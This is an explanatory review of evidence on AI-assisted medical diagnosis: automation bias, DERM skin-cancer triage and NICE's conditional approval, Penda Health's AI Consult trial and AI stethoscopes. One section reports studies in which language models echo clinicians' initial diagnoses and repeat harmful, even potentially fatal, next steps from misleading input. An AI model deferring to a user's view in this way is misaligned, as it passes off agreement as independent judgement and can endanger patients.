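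The trial was too small to detect a modest difference in overall score between the AI-first and AI-second groups. The AI-first group scored significantly higher, by 8.9 percentage points, on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for referral. After the AI-second physicians saw the AI's analysis, their scores on these items rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The AI was better than most of the physicians, so its early influence usually helped. If it had been worse than them, seeing its analysis first might have done harm.

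Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, made a similar comparison with PULSE, a language model that also searches the medical literature. They used 82 difficult cases of hormone disorders, most of them rare. In the serial workflow, five junior specialists diagnosed the cases alone and then revised their answers after seeing PULSE's output. In the concurrent workflow, three other junior specialists and three residents had the output from the start.

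| | First-choice diagnosis correct |
|---|---|
| PULSE alone | 57% |
| Junior specialists alone | 35% |
| Residents alone | 23% |
| Junior specialists, serial | 48% to 56% |
| Junior specialists, concurrent | 45% to 60% |
| Residents, concurrent | 49% to 62% |

All five serial specialists improved with PULSE's help, but none did as well as PULSE alone. They corrected 35% to 47% of their wrong diagnoses, and each corrected more errors than they newly made because of PULSE. This is consistent with the pattern in the meta-analysis.

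The specialists gave their own opinion before seeing PULSE's output, but their final answers agreed with it more closely than those of the physicians who saw it from the start. The groups are too small, and their members too different in experience, to show that the order caused this. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that giving an initial opinion protects against automation bias by itself.

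### When the AI follows the clinician

Seeing the clinician's opinion first can also influence the AI's. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues counted how often the AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses. It did so in 3% of cases when the AI worked without seeing the clinician's answers and in 48% when the clinician entered them first, even though the researchers had instructed the AI to analyze the case itself before considering them. A clinician may mistake this agreement for independent confirmation.

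Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested how clinician input affected 21 configurations of eight language models on 61 published hospital cases. Adding an expert's list of possible diagnoses raised the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points. The expert's list always contained the correct diagnosis, so some of the gain came from copying. A list that omitted the correct diagnosis lowered the share by 5.4 points on average. GPT-4o's share fell by 29.8 points, while the two configurations of Gemini 3 Pro were almost unaffected.

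The misleading lists also included next steps that an inexperienced clinician might plausibly suggest. Doctors had rated these steps by how much harm they could do. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the steps that could lead to death, GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting repeated 26%, and Gemini 3 Pro at its highest setting repeated 11%. In triage, a GP who tells a language model that a patient's chest pain is probably muscular may therefore get a reassuring second opinion that partly repeats her own.

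### Deliberately wrong advice

To measure automation bias, researchers need to know how clinicians respond when the AI is wrong. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) describe the protocol for a randomised trial of physicians making diagnoses with ChatGPT-4o. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the participants had training in AI and could choose whether to consult the model. One group received some recommendations with deliberate errors, and the other received only error-free ones.

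In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) reports that the wrong advice still misled physicians despite the training. The trial compared wrong advice with correct advice, so it shows that the AI's mistakes carried over to physicians' decisions. It doesn't show whether physicians would have done better without AI, because no group worked alone.

Sánchez also describes experiments with mammograms in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI made an incorrect suggestion or missed a cancer. Similarly, a dermatologist who spots 90% of melanomas alone will probably catch fewer than 90% of those the AI misses, because they may be harder than average and she can already see that the AI called them benign. A hospital that used her unaided detection rate as its estimate of c would therefore probably set c too high.

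Experiments may still understate the problem in a service where mistakes are rare. A physician in an experiment who sees several wrong recommendations in an hour has reason to become suspicious. In the earlier example of 1,000 skin referrals, three of the 661 patients whom the AI clears have cancer, or about one in 220, so a reviewer could approve discharges for days without seeing a mistake.

### Losing the skill to review

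Regular use of AI may also make clinicians worse at working without it. The main clinical evidence is a 2025 study of colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist looks inside the bowel for adenomas, benign growths that can become cancer. AI can mark possible adenomas on the live video. In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez describes, endoscopists found an adenoma in 54.8% of patients with AI and 40.4% without it.

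The 2025 study compared examinations done without AI before and after endoscopists began using it routinely. The share in which they found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. They may have come to rely on the AI's marks and searched less carefully without them.

The study was observational, so other explanations are possible. Patients in the later period may have had fewer adenomas, or the endoscopists may have been busier. A comparison group that never used AI would have helped separate these effects from a loss of skill. The study also measured adenomas, most of which never become cancer. Sánchez concludes that the evidence doesn't establish how large or lasting the effect is.

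If reviewers lost skill at the same rate, the share of AI misses they catch might fall from 60% to about 47%. With an AI sensitivity of 95%, they could then wrongly overturn at most 2.5% of correct flags, down from 3.2%, before overall sensitivity fell below that of the AI alone. This is only an illustration, because finding adenomas on live video is a different task from checking an AI's discharges. But a review that improves decisions at first may stop doing so within a few years.

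### Designing the review

The main reason to record a clinician's opinion before showing the AI's output is that a hospital needs an independent opinion to see which decisions the AI changed. Deciding first also gives clinicians regular practice, which might slow any loss of skill. The evidence that this order improves accuracy is weaker. In the Stanford-led trial, it showed no overall advantage, and physicians who saw the AI's output first did better on the decisions that matter most.

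The service should withhold the clinician's opinion from the AI until the AI has produced its own. An image classifier given only a photograph is already independent of that opinion, but a language model given the whole record may be exposed to the clinician's suspicion through the referral letter. Lopez and colleagues found that telling models the clinician was uncertain recovered accuracy lost to misleading input while keeping the benefit of good input. A GP should therefore probably state her doubts as well as her diagnosis.

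Evidence is mixed on whether showing clinicians the AI's own uncertainty improves accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues found that displaying the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average. In Rajpurkar's study, AI helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, while uncertain advice did harm. He proposes that AI read the films it is confident about and clinicians read the rest, seeing the AI's advice only when they are unsure. A registered trial from Lahore University of Management Sciences, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tests the effect of telling physicians how accurate the model usually is and adding a colour-coded confidence signal to each case.

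Limits on what a reviewer may overturn have a firmer basis, since they follow from the algebra. A service mainly worried about missed cancers could let one clinician add a referral but require two to agree before cancelling one. Suppose each clinician wrongly dismisses 10% of flagged cancers. If their mistakes are independent, both will dismiss 1% of flagged cancers, well below the 3.2% limit. In practice they look at the same photograph and tend to make the same mistakes, so the figure would be between 1% and 10%.

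This rule also makes it harder to cancel false alarms. If each clinician alone would correctly dismiss half of them, two who must agree might dismiss as few as a quarter. That could be acceptable for an AI with few false alarms, but it would work poorly for mammography, since radiologists in the Swedish screening trial kept false alarms low by overruling the software.

Whatever limits a hospital chooses, it will need many patients to check whether review is helping. At 60 cancers and three AI misses per 1,000 referrals, the hospital would need about 10,000 referrals to observe 30 misses. Those referrals would also include 570 cancers that the AI correctly flagged, and reviewers could wrongly dismiss about 18 of them before sensitivity fell. Estimates of c will also tend to be too high, because a cancer that both the AI and the reviewer miss does not appear in the hospital's figures until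 it is diagnosed later. To count those cancers, the hospital would have to follow discharged patients through cancer records for a year or more.

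## Skin cancer referrals in England with and without a dermatologist's check

Some English hospitals have a dermatologist check every discharge that DERM recommends, while others let the discharge take effect immediately. Comparing the two arrangements should show what difference the check makes, because both use the same software in the same health service. Researchers have mostly compared DERM with ordinary dermatology instead, and none of the six DERM studies that Walton and colleagues identified was a randomised trial.

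### From photograph to discharge

After a GP's urgent referral, the patient goes to a GP surgery, a community diagnostic centre or a hospital clinic. A healthcare assistant, nurse or medical photographer photographs the lesion using a smartphone with a dermoscopic lens, then uploads the picture. DERM gives the lesion one of seven labels. Three are for cancers (melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma and basal cell carcinoma), two are for pre-cancers (Bowen's disease and actinic keratosis, a scaly patch of sun-damaged skin), and the other two are atypical mole and benign.

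DERM labels each lesion as the most serious type it might be, a rule called its risk hierarchy, so many of its labels are wrong. When Walton and colleagues counted only exact matches, DERM's sensitivity for melanoma stayed near 95%, but its sensitivity for the other two cancers fell substantially, probably because it had labelled many of them as a more serious type. About 7% of all the lesions in their data needed only a routine referral but would have received an urgent one.

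If DERM labels the lesion benign, the hospital either discharges the patient from the urgent pathway at once or waits for a second assessment by a dermatologist, who may work for the hospital or for Skin Analytics. The patient and the GP receive the result, with advice to seek help if the lesion changes.

Many patients never enter this process. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Northern Care Alliance, an NHS trust in Greater Manchester, excludes ulcerated lesions, lesions wider than 2.3 cm and anyone with four or more lesions, in addition to DERM's usual exclusions. Lay members of the NICE committee pointed out that limits on the number of lesions mostly exclude older people.

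### How many cancers DERM finds

Walton and colleagues did the largest independent analysis, using the company's records from Birmingham and London between April 2022 and September 2023. They calculated the sensitivity of 96.1% (95% confidence interval 95.4% to 96.8%) and specificity of 65.4% used in the earlier examples. They also estimated what would happen to eligible lesions if DERM worked without a second read.

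| Outcome | Lesions per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Correctly referred | 171 |
| Unnecessarily referred | 306 |
| Correctly discharged or treated locally | 515 |
| Discharged or treated locally despite being malignant | 8 |

About two of the eight missed lesions would be melanomas or squamous cell carcinomas, and most of the others would be basal cell carcinomas. Eight out of 523 is 1.5%, so the negative predictive value is 98.5%, compared with the company's figure of 99.5%. Clinical Trials Arena cites an NHS report that gives a value of 99.8%, and 98.9% for face-to-face dermatologists. That comparison is fair only if both groups of patients were equally likely to have cancer.

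The estimate that DERM could halve referrals comes from the same analysis and assumes that patients with actinic keratoses and atypical moles would not need a referral. A hospital that sends these patients to a dermatologist will discharge fewer people. The estimate also leaves out ineligible lesions. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* gives an expected discharge rate of about 30%, which is probably a better guide for hospitals.

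In two studies, DERM and dermatologists assessed the same lesions. DERM-005 compared DERM with teledermatology on 782 lesions, and DERM-003 compared it with face-to-face assessment on 585. NICE gives these results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Study | Assessor | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DERM-005 | DERM alone | 94.0% (84.7–98.1) | 73.3% (69.9–76.4) |
| DERM-005 | Teledermatologist | 97.0% (88.7–99.5) | 71.9% (68.4–75.1) |
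| DERM-003 | DERM alone | 96.0% (92.6–98.0) | 45.0% (39.5–50.6) |
| DERM-003 | Face-to-face dermatologist | 93.8% (90.0–96.3) | 77.4% (72.4–81.8) |

The committee noted that the confidence intervals for sensitivity overlapped, and concluded that there was no evidence that DERM was less sensitive than dermatologists. That is true, but neither study tested whether DERM and dermatologists were equivalent. In DERM-005, DERM missed six cancers in every 100 and the teledermatologists missed three. The study was too small to show whether this difference was real, and its results are compatible with DERM missing as many as 15 in 100. The guidance later overstates the evidence by saying it suggests that DERM would not miss more cancers than a dermatologist.

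DERM and the dermatologists raised similar numbers of false alarms in DERM-005, but DERM raised more than twice as many in DERM-003. About 44% of the lesions in DERM-003 were cancers, several times the usual share, so the harmless ones may have been unusually hard to tell apart from cancer. Even so, dermatologists who saw the patients in person raised far fewer false alarms.

Walton and colleagues judged all the DERM studies to be at high risk of bias because they excluded so many lesions, some of which would probably have lowered DERM's accuracy. The DERM-005 figures also appear to come from an analysis in which researchers changed DERM's sensitivity targets after the study to match those in live use.

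In the company's own NHS data, DERM had a sensitivity of 97% for all cancers and 95% for melanoma. The data cover 85,955 lesions, but only 27,747 were assessed by a recent version of DERM and had the final outcome needed to calculate sensitivity.

### What second readers find

An evaluation in Leicestershire followed lesions from DERM's label through the second read to the hospital dermatologist's decision. Walton and colleagues include a table of results that could have shown how many cancers second readers find and how many harmless lesions they send back, but all its numbers are redacted as confidential in the published version. Only the estimated gain in sensitivity, from 95% to about 98%, is public.

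In the Northern Care Alliance study, published in June 2026, Earnshaw and colleagues followed all 1,230 lesions that DERM assessed in the trust's first three months of using it, starting in November 2024. Of these, 711 went straight to a face-to-face appointment. The other 519 went to a remote reviewer, 208 of them because the photograph was unsuitable for the AI.

That left 311 lesions with an AI diagnosis for the reviewers to check. They discharged 231 and sent 80 to a clinic, where dermatologists had 35 biopsied. Four lesions that DERM had classified as benign were cancers: one squamous cell carcinoma and three basal cell carcinomas. Without the review, DERM would have discharged all four patients.

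Four cancers in 311 lesions is 1.3%, and the true share could be higher because nobody biopsied the 231 lesions the reviewers discharged. The reviewers sent 20 patients to clinic for each cancer found, far fewer than the 137 to 172 extra assessments per cancer in the earlier illustration. But with only four cancers, chance could easily have halved or doubled the figure of 20.

DERM labelled three more cancers, including an invasive melanoma, as actinic keratosis. Earnshaw and colleagues count them among seven cancers that an autonomous system might have missed. At this trust, however, all three patients went to a clinic because of that label. They would have been at risk in a hospital that gives actinic keratoses low priority, and the melanoma could have spread while the patient waited.

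Earnshaw and colleagues conclude that it may be too early to drop human review. Their results support keeping it for now, though mainly because of one squamous cell carcinoma, since diagnosing the three basal cell carcinomas late would probably have done less harm.

### A specificity measured on biopsies

In the same study, DERM had a specificity of 21%, compared with 61% for dermatologists. Walton and colleagues calculated a much higher figure for DERM, 65.4%, but from a different group of harmless lesions. Earnshaw and colleagues counted only the 353 lesions that had a biopsy. Doctors seldom biopsy a harmless lesion unless it looks suspicious, so this excluded most of the harmless lesions that were easy to recognise.

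The published percentages imply that 148 of the 353 lesions were cancers and 205 were harmless. DERM had cleared 43 of the harmless ones, which gives the 21% specificity. This calculation leaves out 231 lesions that DERM and the reviewers agreed to discharge, 45 that the reviewers sent to clinic but nobody biopsied, and 393 that went straight to clinic and had no biopsy. If all of these were harmless, DERM's specificity across every lesion it diagnosed was between 36% and 81%, depending on how many of the 393 it had labelled as cancer.

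The study's comparison of sensitivity is also misleading, this time in DERM's favour. DERM scored 95.3% and the dermatologists 88.5%, but the researchers counted a dermatologist as wrong if the first diagnosis on the surgical request form was not cancer. In those cases the dermatologist had still been suspicious enough to request the biopsy that found the cancer, so it would not have been missed.

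The evidence for DERM+, another Skin Analytics device, has a similar limit. Dermsquared's *AAD* (2026) reports that the device detected 93.7% of melanomas in patients who had at least one lesion selected for biopsy. Biopsies give a firm diagnosis, but results from these patients give little indication of how many ordinary harmless moles the device would refer.

In the Manchester study, DERM gave the exact diagnosis for 28.6% of 318 biopsied lesions, compared with 61.6% for dermatologists and 22.5% for the referring GPs. DERM's figure is low largely because of its risk hierarchy. Earnshaw and colleagues worry that a wrong diagnosis from DERM may sway dermatologists, and suggest showing them only whether DERM classifies the lesion as malignant, pre-malignant or benign.

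### 8,391 patients on an autonomous pathway

In October 2026, Lucy Thomas and colleagues presented an autonomous pathway that had handled 8,391 patients at two hospital sites. The AI discharged 31% of patients at one site and 25% at the other. HealthDay reports that teledermatologists discharged a further 24% and 25%, so about half of all patients avoided a face-to-face appointment.

The biopsy rate was 26% to 29%, compared with 43% under conventional face-to-face care. If the groups were similar, many patients avoided an unnecessary biopsy and scar, but hospitals may have sent their more worrying cases to face-to-face clinics, which alone would raise the biopsy rate there.

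The researchers estimated that the pathway saved 2,851 hours of clinicians' time compared with face-to-face care, a 62% gain in capacity. That is about 20 minutes per patient. Much of the saving probably came from teledermatology rather than the AI. Even at the site with more discharges, the AI discharged only 31% of patients. If it had discharged 31% of all 8,391 patients, and each discharge had saved a half-hour appointment, the saving would have been about 1,300 hours, less than half the total. A hospital that already uses teledermatology would probably gain much less than 62%.

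The safety results are too vague to settle whether the second read is needed. HealthDay reports that false negatives were "rare" and that there were no adverse outcomes "within available follow-up", but it doesn't give the number of missed cancers or the length of follow-up. The AI discharged roughly 2,100 to 2,600 people. If 1.3% of them had cancer, as in the Manchester study, the AI would have missed about 27 to 34 cancers. At the company's rate of 0.5%, it would have missed 10 to 13. Either number could be called rare. The length of follow-up matters because a patient with a slow-growing basal cell carcinoma might not return for a long time. La Roche-Posay, a skincare brand owned by L'Oréal, partly funded the study.

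### Accuracy on black and brown skin

Researchers have tested DERM almost entirely on white patients. In the Birmingham and West Suffolk data, Walton and colleagues found 94 lesions with a final diagnosis in people with Fitzpatrick skin types V and VI, the two darkest of the scale's six types. These included one basal cell carcinoma, one case of Bowen's disease and one actinic keratosis, and DERM referred all three.

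Three out of three is very weak evidence, because a system that detected only 40% of such lesions would still detect all three about 6% of the time. DERM also cleared 39 of the 88 benign lesions (44%). Among all patients, the newer version cleared 70% to 73% of benign lesions and the older version cleared 41% to 49%. Because the 88 lesions included some assessed by the older version, these figures cannot show whether people with darker skin receive more false alarms.

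More recent company data also showed no missed cancers in this group, which NICE took as a sign that DERM was equally accurate. But the committee thought there was too little data to drop the professional's review, and NHS England wants that review to continue throughout the three years of evidence gathering.

Evidence on darker skin will accumulate slowly, because fewer than 0.5% of UK skin cancer diagnoses are in people from Black and Asian ethnic groups. Skin Analytics says DERM has found more than 25,000 cancers. If DERM's patients resembled the national population, at most about 125 of those cancers would be in Black or Asian patients. Clinical experts told NICE that studies should measure skin tone with a spectrophotometer, which measures melanin more accurately than the Fitzpatrick scale does.

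The required review may protect patients with darker skin less than it seems to. Skin Analytics told NICE that clinicians are also less accurate with darker skin, and that Black and Asian patients more often end up on routine waiting lists as a result. The company has an interest in arguing this, but NICE agrees that skin cancer is harder to detect in people with darker skin and that late diagnosis has led to worse outcomes for them. A reviewer who has seen few melanomas on dark skin may not recognise one that DERM has missed.

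### NICE's conditional approval

NICE's committee first recommended more research on DERM, not routine use. The final guidance, published in May 2025, allows NHS teledermatology services to use DERM for three years while they and the company collect evidence. NICE can withdraw the recommendation if they don't collect it, and will decide after the three years whether the NHS should adopt DERM routinely.

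The change came after complaints that the committee had not followed NICE's own process. Under the rules in NICE's committee meeting papers, *Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions* (2024), a technology can receive conditional approval if patients and professionals accept it to some extent, its risks are acceptable and there is acceptable evidence of potential benefit. Research-only use is more suitable if there is significant uncertainty about the risks, the benefits or how the technology fits into NHS care.

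DERM arguably fits both descriptions. A resolution panel decided that, under the rules, the committee's findings of some acceptance, evidence of potential benefit and ways to reduce the risks should have led to conditional approval. The panel was ruling on how the committee had reached its decision, so the approval is not a finding that autonomous DERM is safe.

Under the guidance, hospitals should monitor DERM's accuracy and use a healthcare professional's review "when necessary", but that review is required only for people with black or brown skin. NHS England suggests that each site consider starting with a second read. A site "can move to autonomous use" once there is local confidence in how it is using DERM. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* describes NHS England's updated guidance of December 2025 more strongly, as recommending that trusts make this move. Local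 confidence is a loose standard because a hospital could gain it from smooth administration without having seen enough cancers to know how many DERM misses.

NICE updated the guidance in March 2026. It revised the list of evidence that hospitals and the company need to collect, and changed a section that covered black and brown skin in the 2025 version, after feedback on clinical practice. The recommendations stayed the same.

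### Fewer patients or another queue

NICE was unsure whether DERM would free up dermatologists' time or only move their patients. In DERM-005, DERM and the teledermatologists had almost the same specificity, so a hospital with good teledermatology might discharge about as many people without the AI. DERM would then save dermatologists time looking at photographs, but few clinic appointments.

Clinical experts also feared that patients with skin conditions DERM cannot diagnose, such as psoriasis, would simply move to the routine queue. There is some evidence against this, as 12% of patients in the autonomous pathway went on to routine follow-up, compared with 27% under standard teledermatology, according to HealthDay. These figures may not include people who went back to their GP and were referred again months later. NICE has asked hospitals to record how many benign lesions they redirect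 to non-urgent care and how many patients still need a face-to-face appointment.

Skin Analytics expects larger gains from the rollout in the South East. Its modelling suggests that hospitals could safely discharge up to a third of urgent skin referrals before the first appointment, freeing 13,500 consultant hours a year. This projection counts hours freed from the urgent pathway. If many of those patients join the routine queue, dermatologists will need some of the hours to see them.

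Keeping the second read would use up some of the saving, and NIHR ARC KSS warns that a national service would have to find the dermatologists to do it. The reading may be manageable. GPs in England made over 650,000 urgent skin cancer referrals in 2023/24. If DERM marked 30% for discharge, dermatologists would have 195,000 cases to read, or about six a week for each of the 659 consultants counted in England in a 2021 report. Seeing the patients whom readers send back would take more time than the reading.

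### Objections and replies

The British Association of Dermatologists does not yet accept discharge by AI alone. In The Independent's *New AI tool to spot skin cancer to be used in NHS*, it recommends that all patients "should have some input from a dermatologist" until there is more evidence. NICE replies that monitoring, advice to patients and local oversight can keep the risk acceptable while hospitals gather that evidence. A hospital that reviews every case learns less about what happens without a review, but it can still measure many of DERM's mistakes, as the Manchester study did, without discharging the patients concerned.

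The association also told the committee that DERM needs high specificity as well as high sensitivity, or it will add to dermatologists' workload. The association feared that GPs who relied on the AI might refer more people. NICE's evidence on discharge rates does not show whether this would happen, because the rates cover only patients whom GPs have already referred.

Only 17% of hospital consultants in Leicestershire felt confident that the AI could reliably tell benign from malignant lesions, and 33% thought it benefited the trust. The 18 professionals interviewed at four other evaluation sites were more favourable. They found the second read reassuring but would accept its eventual removal if the data supported it. Some clinicians feared that DERM would lead to more biopsies. The lower biopsy rate on the autonomous pathway partly addresses that concern, though the comparison was with face-to-face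 care, not teledermatology.

In interviews with 21 people who had been offered DERM, most of the praise was for how quickly staff assessed them, although some said a professional's review was important to their acceptance of AI. Lay committee members feared missed cancers, and also that people would not trust an all-clear from software and would return to their GP, which would undo part of the saving. NICE and NHS England respond that hospitals should explain how accurate the AI is and ask for consent. The 86% agreement rate for autonomous decisions suggests that most patients will accept one when asked, but they may still doubt the result afterwards.

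Some objections concern access more than accuracy. Patients who cannot leave home, including many in nursing homes, may be unable to reach a photography clinic, and they may be more likely than most to have a worrying lesion. However, the lay members thought some people would find it less embarrassing to show a lesion to a camera than to a doctor, and might seek help sooner.

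## How AI advice changes non-specialists' decisions

DERM assesses patients whom a GP has already decided to refer. AI can also advise a GP, nurse or clinical officer before they decide whether to refer. In large randomised trials of such advice in Kenya and Britain, clinicians made limited use of it.

### The Penda Health trial

Clinical officers provide much of Kenya's primary care. They hold a three-year diploma and often have no senior colleague to consult. Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult into the electronic record its officers use. As an officer fills in the record, a language model (GPT-4o) checks the entries and shows green for no concern, yellow for a minor concern or red for a critical one. The tool is assistive because the officer decides what to do.

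Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, report the randomised trial that Ranji cited. They assigned 103 officers at 16 clinics, 52 to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and analysed results for 9,347.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as a return with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or a delayed referral. Research assistants phoned the patients on days 3 and 14. A panel of Kenyan family physicians, who did not know which officers had used AI, then decided which events counted as treatment failures.

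Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). In the table, an odds ratio below 1 means the outcome was less common with AI.

| Outcome | Adjusted odds ratio with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 |
| Death or hospital admission | 0.77 | 0.30 to 1.94 |
| Appropriate diagnosis in the notes | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
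| Appropriate treatment plan in the notes | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |
| Correct antibiotic use | 0.86 | 0.48 to 1.55 |
| New diagnosis of hypertension | 0.85 | 0.67 to 1.08 |
| Referral of malnourished children to a nutritionist | 1.14 | 0.61 to 2.13 |

The panel rated the AI group's diagnoses and plans higher in a review of 2,000 visits. But it was rating written notes, and officers could copy the AI's suggestions into them, so part of the improvement may be in the notes rather than in the care. The researchers found no clear difference in specific decisions, such as antibiotic prescribing and referral to a nutritionist, although some of the confidence intervals are wide.

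The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. The results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so a modest benefit remains possible. Many primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does, which leaves little room for better decisions to improve outcomes. According to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, researchers might need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions.

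### Why the raw and adjusted results differ

In the raw figures, the odds of treatment failure were slightly higher for patients whose officers had AI than for those whose officers did not (odds ratio about 1.08). After Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds were lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77).

The two groups drew patients from the clinics in different proportions. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 90 to the AI group and 585 to the control group. If treatment failed more often at the clinics that supplied most of the AI group's patients, AI would look worse in the raw totals even if it helped at every clinic. The table illustrates this with invented figures.

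| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 93 of 3,000 (3.1%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 101 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) |

AI lowers the failure rate at both clinics, but the AI group has a higher rate overall because three-quarters of its patients attended the clinic with sicker patients. Differences between officers can have a similar effect. If one busy officer has many failures, the raw total includes them all, while the model attributes some of them to that officer rather than the AI.

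This explanation is an inference from the uneven spread of patients. The estimates for individual clinics are consistent with it, since 14 of the 16 favour AI. But the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average, so these are not 14 independent pieces of evidence.

The adjusted figure is the fairer comparison, but its confidence interval includes 1, so it does not show that AI reduced treatment failure. The researchers also lost contact with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the control group. Each group had only about 100 treatment failures, so a few more among the patients they lost contact with could noticeably change the estimate.

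### A thousand red alerts

The panel also reviewed 1,000 of the AI's red alerts. It rated the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 494 cases and mostly so in 424 (together about 92%), neutral in 40, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42.

Officers fully followed the advice in 195 of 1,000 cases (19.5%), partly followed it in 573 and did not follow it in 232. The panel considered 716 of these decisions (71.6%) unjustified. Officers did not fully follow the advice in at least 521 of the unjustified decisions, since they fully followed it only 195 times overall. Most of the advice was sound, so officers probably failed to use much of the good advice they received.

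This is evidence that a clinician's final decision can be a weak point, as Emanuel argues, but it is much weaker evidence for removing the clinician, because no patient in the trial received care from the AI alone. AI Consult also works from what an officer has written, so somebody still has to interview and examine the patient.

The sample also includes only cases in which the AI raised an alarm, so it cannot show how often the AI missed a problem, but an earlier study in the same clinics gives some idea. Physicians who reviewed the notes found diagnostic errors in 20.5% of visits where the AI's last signal on the diagnosis was green, and treatment errors in 33.6% of visits where its last signal on treatment was green. If Penda had let officers' plans go ahead whenever the AI showed green, many of these errors would have reached patients.

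To judge whether the officers were a useful safeguard, Penda would need to know how many of the 42 unsafe or inappropriate pieces of advice they rejected, which can't be worked out from the overall totals. It is also unclear whether patients would have done better if the officers had followed more of the sound advice, because the panel judged the advice and not its effect on recovery.

### The earlier study in the same clinics

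That earlier study ran at 15 of Penda's clinics from January to April 2025. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult. Penda gave half of the clinicians in each clinic access to the tool. Outside physicians then rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had it. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, and several of its employees were co-authors.

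The physicians found diagnostic errors in about 29% of visits in the AI group and 35% in the comparison group, a relative reduction of 16%. They found treatment errors in about 49% and 57% of visits, a relative reduction of 13%. Treatment failed in only about 2% of patients in the later trial, so most of what physicians call an error probably does not lead to a failure within two weeks. The physicians also disagreed often, and two who rated the same visit agreed on whether it contained an error only modestly more often than expected by chance.

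Patients reported no clear benefit in this study either. In a follow-up call eight days after their visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% in the control group said they were not feeling better. The difference could easily be due to chance, and fewer than 40% of patients answered the call.

Patients' behavior after a visit can also be misleading. Patients who got inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who got only appropriate ones (12.3%). When an officer rightly withholds an antibiotic, the patient may therefore be dissatisfied and go to another clinic. If a patient goes back to primary care with symptoms that would have cleared up anyway, a trial like Penda's could count the visit as a treatment failure.

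At first, clinicians with the tool left red alerts unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about as often as colleagues who could not see the alerts. Some clinicians with the tool wrote their notes only after the patient had gone to collect medicines. Penda then appointed a clinician at each clinic to coach colleagues, and told clinicians how often they left alerts unresolved compared with their peers. The share of visits with unresolved red alerts fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% in the control group. The tool reduced treatment errors by 4% in the first month and by 13% after the coaching began.

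Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives or enforcement in their trial, which may help explain why officers ignored so much advice. Penda's coaching increased use of the tool, but the median visit in the earlier study took 16.4 minutes with AI and 13.0 without it. At that pace, an officer would see about a fifth fewer patients in a shift. In the later trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups.

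The first study may also have reduced the difference the trial could detect between its groups. Clinicians with AI Consult got an initial red alert in 45% of visits at the start of the study and 35% at the end, so they seem to have learned to avoid some mistakes. The trial began four days later, and any of those clinicians who joined its control group would have kept what they had learned.

Korom and colleagues also describe two deaths. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat was seen by a clinician in the control group. AI Consult was running in the background and raised several red alerts recommending closer examination of the heart and lungs, but the clinician could not see them. The other patient was an infant with low oxygen, whose clinician had access to the tool. It recommended giving oxygen, but the alerts did not display reliably at that stage and the clinician may never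 have seen them. Such cases are too rare for either study to measure an effect, but a warning about urgency could matter most in them.

### AI stethoscopes in British general practice

Unlike AI Consult, which runs automatically, an AI stethoscope helps only if the clinician uses it. The device in the TRICORDER trial records 15 seconds of heart sounds and a simple electrocardiogram (ECG), and three algorithms then indicate whether the patient has a weakly pumping heart, atrial fibrillation or valve disease. A GP can use the result to decide whether the patient needs further tests or a specialist.

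*Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 96 British practices to receive the stethoscopes and training, and 109 to continue with usual care. Together, the practices had about 1.55 million registered patients. After 12 months, the researchers compared the rates of new heart failure diagnoses among all patients, including those never examined with the device. This intention-to-treat analysis preserves the fairness of the random assignment.

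The rate in the AI practices was 0.94 times that in the others (confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02), so the trial found no evidence that supplying the stethoscopes increased detection. The researchers had also hoped that GPs would diagnose more heart failure before patients needed hospital admission, but they found no difference in where patients were diagnosed.

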